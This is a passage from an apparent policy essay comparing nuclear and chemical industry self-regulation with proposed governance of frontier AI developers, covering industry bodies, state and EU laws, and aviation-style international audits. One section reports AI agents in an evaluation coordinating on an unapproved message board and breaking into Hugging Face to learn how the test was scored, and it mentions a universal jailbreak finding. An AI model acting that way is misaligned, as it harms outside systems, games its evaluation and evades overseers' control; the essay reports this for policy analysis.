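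The Paks plant in Hungary was one of WANO's keenest members. In April 2003 its equipment for cleaning fuel failed, badly damaging the fuel. The event rated 3 on the international scale, which runs up to 7. Ales John, the chairman of WANO's Moscow centre, blamed inadequate design and operation of the equipment, too much reliance on a well-known contractor, and a lack of independent supervision. He told the Berlin meeting that a poor safety culture had developed throughout the organisation. This surprised people because the plant had been so well regarded.

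Hungary had a national regulator, and there is no sign that WANO's reviewers had found these weaknesses but failed to get Paks to fix them. Reviewers who spend two weeks watching the plant's own staff may never see a contractor's cleaning job. WANO needed to look more closely at temporary equipment and at a member that seemed to be doing well, rather than gain more leverage over Paks.

WANO drew a similar lesson at the time. It looked for causes shared by several serious events and called one of them, the mistaken belief that performance was still good, the "most deadly of all". Mike Harrison, a manager at British Energy's Sizewell B, warned readers of WANO's magazine that a plant with ten or more good years behind it was probably now at risk. The danger of complacency is real, but many plants had good records by then, so many of the accidents would probably happen at such plants anyway.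 Harrison's warning would be stronger if these plants had more than their share of serious events, but he did not say whether they did.

### Responsible Care, with and without outside checks

Much of the statistical evidence on self-regulation without penalties comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

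King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how lenient the program was. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

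King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American plants must file by law. They covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it was. Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. So for each type of product and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

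E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and α, β₁ and β₂ are estimated from the data. A plant that emitted more than E* was dirtier than expected. A company's score was the average for its plants, with large plants counting for more.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than comparable companies, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell which members followed the codes and which had only signed them.

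The evidence that members improved more slowly is fairly weak. The result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution than that it slowed them down.

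King and Lenox thought INPO had done better partly because the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Rees. They note that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessments and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, this gives INPO too much credit, because the shutdown followed a tip from engineers who worked there. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had fewer companies to deal with and that government regulation limited competition between them. British Energy, by contrast, had to sell its power in a competitive market, and its managers were under pressure to cut costs.

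A more basic difference is that WANO sends outsiders to inspect plants, whereas Responsible Care originally let companies assess themselves. Responsible Care may therefore have failed because it lacked inspections rather than penalties. This explanation can be tested, because from 2005 the programme required members to get certificates from independent auditors.

The auditors seem to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect.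 Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. And if the auditors only checked whether companies followed the codes, a company could pass without emitting any less.

These results are still evidence against relying on good outside reviewers alone. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes need both impartial evaluation and outside pressure, either from campaigning organisations or from the threat of government regulation. WANO has the evaluation, probably of a much higher quality than a chemical auditor's, but it keeps the results confidential, so campaigners can't see them.

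There is also favourable evidence about Responsible Care from before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that taking part reduced accidents by 69.3 per cent, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. Because companies chose whether to join, they used differences in how hard regulators were pressing companies over pollution, which made some more likely to join than others. This method works only if the pressure did not also make plants safer in other ways, and it might have. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or very roughly 15 per cent if the starting accident rate was the same.

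Even the smaller figure would be worth having, and it fits WANO's record of doing best where improvements pay for themselves. Managers welcome advice on preventing explosions because an explosion damages the company's own plant, but a company has less reason to pay to reduce toxic emissions, which mostly harm other people.

Self-regulation can also weaken the shared fear that is supposed to make it work. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm a chemical accident did to other companies rose after a major industry crisis, then fell once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. That was a success if investors were right to feel reassured, but a company that suffers less from other companies' accidents also has less reason to press those companies to prevent them.

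### Whether the regulator knows, and whether it would act

For an operator deciding whether to ignore a finding, p depends on how likely the regulator is to learn of the fault and how likely it is to act once it knows. The common explanation covers only whether the country has a regulator.

In the earlier invented example, a strong backstop gave p = 0.2. Suppose this came from a 50 per cent chance of learning about the fault and a 40 per cent chance of then ordering a shutdown. If an equally strict regulator had only a 5 per cent chance of learning about the fault, p would fall to 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is the figure for an operator with hardly any backstop. An operator whose tough regulator is unlikely to learn about the fault can ignore its reviewers almost as safely as one with no real regulator.

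Regulation failed at different points in these cases. NISA knew something about TEPCO's tsunami risk but was unlikely to act, and in 1986 PECo had little reason to fear that the NRC would act on what it knew about Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the regulators were willing to act but did not at first understand what was wrong.

A regulator does not have to read the peer review to be useful, since its own inspectors may notice the same fault. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied other American industries from 1993 to 2003, looking at plants subject to the Clean Air Act whose owners had promised to regulate themselves. Companies were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without being explicitly threatened.

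That is close to how INPO and the NRC divide the work, with regular inspection by the NRC and private criticism from INPO. But Short and Toffel also found that companies with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through. Self-regulation therefore works least well on the companies that most need to improve, and Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

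Some regulators outside the United States do learn of WANO's findings from the operators. A company's briefing is less reliable than the report itself, because the company can choose what to mention, but British Energy's briefing let inspectors ask what the company was doing about each point. There is no public evidence that any insurer outside the United States bases its premiums on WANO's results.

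WANO's leverage therefore probably varies widely between countries, even when its reviewers do equally good work. An operator faces much of the pressure that an American operator does, apart from the insurance, if its regulator has inspectors on site and has shut plants before. Operators can ignore the same criticism if their regulator answers to the ministry that owns the plant or seldom visits.

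## AI review bodies and the governments behind them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no equivalent of INPO and don't send teams to inspect one another. Some outsiders test their models or investigate accidents, but they need the developer's permission and can't punish it. Governments have power over developers, and the US government has already kept some models off the market, but no government has clearly tied that power to what reviewers find.

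### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry's own safety body is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members use it to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. It also publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

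The Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, and it has announced no procedure for dealing with a member that ignores its guidance. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, points out that it has no legal authority or government oversight, and that no company has to join. If a member's model turned out to be dangerous, other members might hear about it, but only that member could decide to hold the model back.

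WANO also started by helping its members exchange experience and added reviews a few years later. The Forum could therefore do the same, but would probably find it harder. American utilities could lend INPO their engineers without much fear of losing customers to one another. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn valuable commercial secrets. Developers that agreed on when to delay a model could also break antitrust law.

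Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are fairly hopeful about such consortia. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function by using AI companies' expertise and resources. They make five recommendations to consortia, including the Forum, and two to national regulators, so they evidently expect governments to play some part.

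The nuclear cases support the case for AI review bodies where a company is glad to learn of a fault, as Darlington's managers were. PECo's experience at Peach Bottom gives much less reason to think that a consortium could get an unwilling developer to delay a profitable model.

### METR and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August.

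METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

These conclusions must have rested largely on OpenAI's own records, since Hugging Face could see only what reached its computers. METR had no legal right to those records, and OpenAI could have refused to share them or picked an investigator it expected to be more lenient. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders examine such an embarrassing failure, especially since PECo had tried to keep INPO from seeing its file on the sleeping operators.

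METR also published its findings, which WANO would not have done. METR could not make OpenAI change anything, but it could inform people who had more power. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The break-in was already public, so the state might well have sued without METR's report. But anyone arguing about the company's safeguards can now use an outsider's account of how many agents took part and why.

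The lawsuit may make the next investigation harder. If an outside report can help a state sue, a developer's lawyers have a reason to advise against inviting investigators in, just as TEPCO's engineers had a reason to hide cracks. A government could avoid this problem by requiring an outside investigation after a serious incident.

Routine testing of models also depends on invitations. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, METR had a month of access to unreleased models at four developers in the spring of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. It found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards, and published the result. But the institute is not a regulator and could not have stopped the release.

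Companies usually grant this kind of access for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A tester who wants to be invited back therefore has some reason to be lenient. WANO is in a better position here because its members have accepted an obligation to host reviews.

### State laws and their small fines

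California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework explains how the company tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

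New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers.

In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

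The fines are too small to make a developer delay an important model. Even the smallest company that the California and New York laws cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue. PECo's fine for the sleeping operators was similarly trivial.

The laws may do more by putting a company's promises on record. If a developer publishes a framework and then breaks it, customers, investors and courts can hold that against it. But a developer can avoid this by promising very little. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, objects in its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

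The same weakness could undermine the audits in Illinois, as it may have undermined the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. If auditors mostly check whether a company has followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily.

Fear of being sued for damages may not fill the gap. Thomas argues that developers will discount the risk of a catastrophe because they could never pay for the damage. He is also sceptical that insurers could do for AI what NEIL does for American nuclear plants. In cybersecurity, insurers struggled for decades because companies' data was secret and soon out of date. They eventually reduced losses, mostly by getting customers to adopt basic precautions such as installing updates promptly. Such precautions are useful, but they wouldn't show insurers whether a new frontier model was safe.

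### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

European law gives a regulator much stronger powers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

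The AI Act comes closest of these laws to giving a reviewer the kind of support that INPO gets from the NRC. If METR or the Forum found a serious fault, a developer would have to consider that the Commission might examine the same model. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, so developers have little evidence of how readily it will use them, and at Peach Bottom the NRC's legal powers were not enough until it used them.

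The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer could keep a model off that market and still use it at its American offices. Such internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

### How Washington has blocked releases

No federal statute requires frontier developers to have their models approved. But in June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

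The same month, American export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the measures were excessive for the actual risk, according to 杨's Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. ARI complains that the administration regularly blocks releases using criteria it has not specified.

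So American developers do face an authority that is willing to stop them. This does surprisingly little to strengthen a reviewer, because a company can't tell whether fixing a fault will protect it. The simple model of when an operator fixes a fault left this problem out by assuming that a repair removes the danger of punishment. If it only reduces the danger, the first term on the right-hand side should be

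(p₁ − p₂) × L

where p₁ is the chance that the authority acts if the company leaves the fault alone, and p₂ is the chance that it acts even after a repair.

In the invented example, the penalty L was 400 and a strong backstop gave a 0.2 chance of punishment. If an unpredictable authority would still act with a probability of 0.18 after the repair, the repair saves the company only 0.02 × 400 = 8 in expected penalties, the same as with hardly any backstop. The government could give reviewers much more leverage, without harsher penalties, by announcing which findings would lead it to block a model.

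### An AI version of FINRA

Developers' complaints about these interventions made room for a different arrangement. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

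Under Hassabis's plan, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, companies would submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, they would have to do so to release a model in the United States. The industry would supply the money and computing power, and independent technical experts would run the reviews. 杨 reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

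Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The industry would pay for the body, which would answer to the SEC. It was unclear what the body would test, or what the SEC, which has no special expertise in AI, would do.

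Thomas had already made a more detailed case for such a body in April. Securities brokers have to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules that the SEC must approve, examines its more than 3,000 member firms, and can fine a firm or ban it permanently. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts. Small rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

Thomas wants Congress to create a new agency and have it recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the AI equivalent of FINRA. Every developer above a certain size would have to join and would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency would approve. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge would have to run further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the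 company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

Thomas's Forum would be quite different from peer review because it would have its own power to punish, whereas INPO depends partly on its members' fear of what the NRC will do. Developers' staff might be less candid with the Forum, because they would be talking to people who could suspend their model. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping a confidential review team separate from the people who enforce the rules, though developers might not trust the separation.

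Compulsory membership also binds a developer's rivals, an advantage that is less clear in the nuclear cases. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. When Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models in 2026, it explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the simple model, the loss of customers is part of C, the cost of the repair.

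Suppose again that a repair costs 40, and that 30 of this is business lost to rivals who skip the repair. If all the rivals have to make it too, the cost falls to 10, and even the weak penalties in the earlier example, which came to 13, would be enough. A common rule can therefore help even when the body behind it has only weak penalties, as long as members believe their rivals will obey. But an American body could not promise its members that foreign rivals would follow the same rule.

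Some supporters of private governance want to create shared liability on purpose. In the version Thomas describes, the government would certify several private bodies and protect their members from some lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose the protection. Each AI company would therefore have a stake in the others' safety, much as American utilities did after Three Mile Island.

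Thomas objects that some of these bodies could have very few members, which would weaken peer pressure. This may be wrong, since peers can watch one another more closely in a small group. A more serious problem is that the government might never decertify a whole body for one member's mistake, because the penalty would be so drastic. WANO's threat to expel a member is weak for the same reason.

### The critics

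Nguyen and colleagues, who have worked on AI inside and outside the US government, think a body like FINRA could work but worry about who would pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose products they rated, and the public stopped trusting the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues want money from neutral sources to pay for writing the safety standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

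Nguyen and colleagues also point to problems that INPO never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets. Nobody yet knows how to measure a frontier model's safety reliably, and a company may change a model soon after the tests. They would therefore rather certify a company's procedures and keep monitoring them than certify one version of a model. That is closer to what INPO does when it watches how a plant's staff work.

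ARI's blueprint would give the industry less power. Government examiners would inspect each developer from the start, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private auditors might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. These rules would cover models that a company uses only internally, so they could have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A 30-day review before release, as in Hassabis's plan, might have come too late.

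Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has the opposite worry, that an AI regulator would answer to the White House. He writes that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis would rather have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check that developers follow them.

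His model is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973 and controlled it for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed, and in 2001 it became independent of the firms that paid for it. This is a good example of how to keep politicians away from technical rules, but the reform took pressure from a regulator, and companies follow the standards because more than 140 jurisdictions require them to. An AI standards board would still need somebody to penalise a company that failed its audit, and in the United States this might well be an agency that the president controls.

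A president who can tell a regulator to punish a company can also tell it to leave the company alone. Former NRC officials worry about this kind of White House pressure on nuclear safety. The danger may be greater in AI, which has perhaps a dozen developers, all rich and some close to the president. Thomas accepts that each member of such a small group would have great influence, but argues that a regulator could watch a dozen companies far more closely than thousands of brokers.

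### From a draft order to a voluntary accord

As of early December 2026, none of the proposals for a body like FINRA has become law. In August, the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to maintain strong internal controls and hire an independent external auditor to assess them. A committee of its board will read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

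Under the accord, if an auditor finds a serious problem, only the directors have to be told. That is better than telling only the chief executive, but PECo's directors acted only after the NRC had shut the plant, and the accord provides no such pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a critic of the accord, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

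Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that its members include Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he knows FINRA well. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), he may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Nguyen, writing alone in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, argued that self-regulation can be effective but needs the government and others to take part.

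The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which should fall around mid-February 2027. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning will carry more weight if Clayton explains what he would do to a company that ignored it. A new industry body would also need to make clear what would happen to companies that ignored it. If it could only report to a company's directors, it would add little to the auditors that the companies have already promised to hire.

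## How global AI peer review could get force without a world government

An American body, however strong, could not send reviewers into a Chinese developer or make a French one delay a model. Governments and companies have already set up three international arrangements, but none sends anyone to inspect a developer, and a company that ignores them loses very little. A global review body would need to get its force from an organization that can already harm a developer's business, such as a national regulator, a large customer or a chip supplier, as has been done in aviation for decades.

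### What crosses borders now

Since February 2025, AI companies have been able to report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The code is a voluntary list of 11 actions that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, such as assessing risks and reporting on them publicly. The OECD publishes each company's report in full.

The scheme received 25 reports in 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. A simpler version followed in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it. By 19 November the OECD listed 35 reports for the year, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had pledged to report but were not yet on the 2026 list, and Meta and xAI were not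 on it either. Chinese developers can't take part, because the scheme is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership or have adopted its AI recommendation.

OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. The scheme's only penalty is removal from a web page of participants, which the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says may happen if a company stops reporting, gives false information or acts contrary to its report.

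*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the first 24 reports and 110 survey responses. It found that writing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. But most of the reports were too general to verify, and most companies did not clearly separate what they had done from what they planned to do. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested ranking or scoring the reports, participants objected. The scheme therefore lacks reviewers and grades like INPO's.

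Government testing institutes have their own ten-member network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and made the UK the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and getting a model to show its full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as advice for outside evaluators.

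The network has no rules for companies, but its work could still matter a great deal to a future review body. If testers in London and Tokyo measure the same model differently, the developer can pick the more favorable result and dispute the other. WANO's reviewers use shared written criteria, and AI reviewers would need something similar.

Of the three arrangements, only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments include Chinese companies. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

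On paper, this promise could stop a company from releasing a profitable model, but eight of the 20 companies had not published a full framework by about the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, while IBM and Samsung had published more limited documents. All eight remained on the list of signatories. The companies that did publish frameworks chose their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have crossed them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

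Companies keep making new promises of this kind. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles. Developers are evidently willing to sign international documents, but they have yet to accept one that lets foreign reviewers in.

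### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

In one respect, peer review should be easier for AI than for nuclear power, because it could involve fewer companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international governance could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, whereas INPO has 22 members and WANO has about 120. The heads of ten companies could meet often and would soon know which of them was cutting corners on safety. They would also share some of the fear that unites American utilities, since a disaster at one developer could lead governments to restrict them all.

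But AI companies compete directly, which most nuclear utilities do not, so they have trade secrets to guard from one another's reviewers. Cooperation has also brought legal trouble. *안전 명목으로 AI 개발 속조조절 담합?* (유진, 2026) reported that four AI companies faced an American antitrust suit in September 2026 over an agreement between their leaders to slow development. A review body could reduce both problems by drawing its teams from government institutes, universities and former employees, but it would then lose some of the current, practical knowledge that makes peer review valuable.

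Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. WANO managed to bring rivals together in 1989, but Soviet and American engineers could discuss a power reactor's pumps without revealing much of military value. A report on how a model breaks into computer networks would be useful to any intelligence service. TEPCO kept security information from most of its own staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and an American developer would presumably share even less with a visiting Chinese engineer.

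Reviewers could avoid some of this secrecy by checking a company's procedures instead of its models, an approach Nguyen and colleagues favour for other reasons. Reviewers could ask whether the safety team can stop a launch, who reads the logs of internal agents and how quickly staff fix known weaknesses. The answers would rarely be state secrets, though they could still embarrass the company.

A nuclear accident is also hard to hide. Workers at a Swedish plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. If thieves copy a model and use it in another country, or a model gives someone a small but crucial piece of help with a weapon, investigators may never connect the harm to the developer. Regulators, insurers and other companies react to accidents, so they would put less pressure on a developer whose failures nobody could trace. Inspections before anything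 goes wrong would therefore matter more in AI than in nuclear power.

### How aviation audits work

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country licenses its own airlines, and other countries accept those licences as long as the licensing country meets minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes the standards. In 1996 it began to assess, by invitation only, how well governments enforced them, and in 1999 it made the audits compulsory.

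ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation regulator, not its airlines. They look at the regulator's laws, its inspectors' training and how it decides that an airline is fit to fly. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or fine anyone. If it finds a serious problem that the government doesn't fix, it tells other governments, which then decide what to do about airlines from that country.

In early 2015, ICAO found serious faults in how Thailand's regulator had certified the country's airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO publicly flagged the country. Thailand replaced the regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The airlines were losing business because their government had been lax, so they had a strong reason to want a stricter regulator.

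Authorities in large markets also judge foreign aviation safety themselves. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. When a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines from its airspace. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and cleared the last of them in 2018.

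ICAO needs only the power to inspect and report. Governments can then punish the faults it finds by deciding who may land in their territory, a power they already had. A global AI review body could divide the work the same way, without asking any country to accept orders from abroad.

Trager and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, an International AI Organisation. According to Belfield, it would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, whereas an AI version of the IAEA would inspect companies and data centres itself. Peer review could be part of certification. A country would earn its certificate partly by requiring its developers to host international reviews and by acting on serious findings.

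Aviation's system depends heavily on who needs whose market. Thailand needed Japanese passengers, but a small country would hesitate to ban every American airline. An airline that flies only at home has little to fear from foreign regulators. Aircraft also have to land somewhere, whereas anyone can download an AI model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work). Restricting access would hurt a company that sells its model to foreign businesses, but it would do little about a model with published weights or one that a developer uses only internally.

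### Licences and markets

The developer's own government is the most direct substitute for a world enforcer. A national law could require every frontier developer to host an international review team and show serious findings to the regulator, which could withhold a licence until the company dealt with them. Only the home government can easily regulate models that a company uses internally. Belfield describes how such a licence might grow out of existing rules. The rules would first require companies to notify the government of a large training run, later to submit a risk assessment before starting one, and eventually to get approval before releasing the model.

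The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If governments let an international review count towards national audit duties, developers would have a practical reason to accept one. But governments may protect their own companies. Japan's former regulator had the power to press TEPCO about the tsunami risk and did not use it. A government that believes it is in a race with China, or with the United States, may be just as reluctant to press its own developers.

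Foreign regulators can put pressure on a developer when its home government won't. The European Commission can already restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and it could treat an unresolved finding from an international review as a reason to investigate. The developer might respond by leaving Europe, or by asking its own government to retaliate on trade. Either response becomes less attractive as regulators in more markets apply the same pressure.

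Governments and large companies can also give peer review force through their purchasing, which needs no new regulator. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the 57 countries and one region supporting the Hiroshima process consider companies' reports when they award contracts. Most current reports are too vague for this. A confidential summary from reviewers who had been inside the company would be far more useful to a ministry choosing between two models, though the company that lost the contract would surely challenge it.

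### Chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which links access to nuclear technology to inspections.

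Regulators would also need to know whether anyone was using the chips for secret training. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test shows the auditor whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing.

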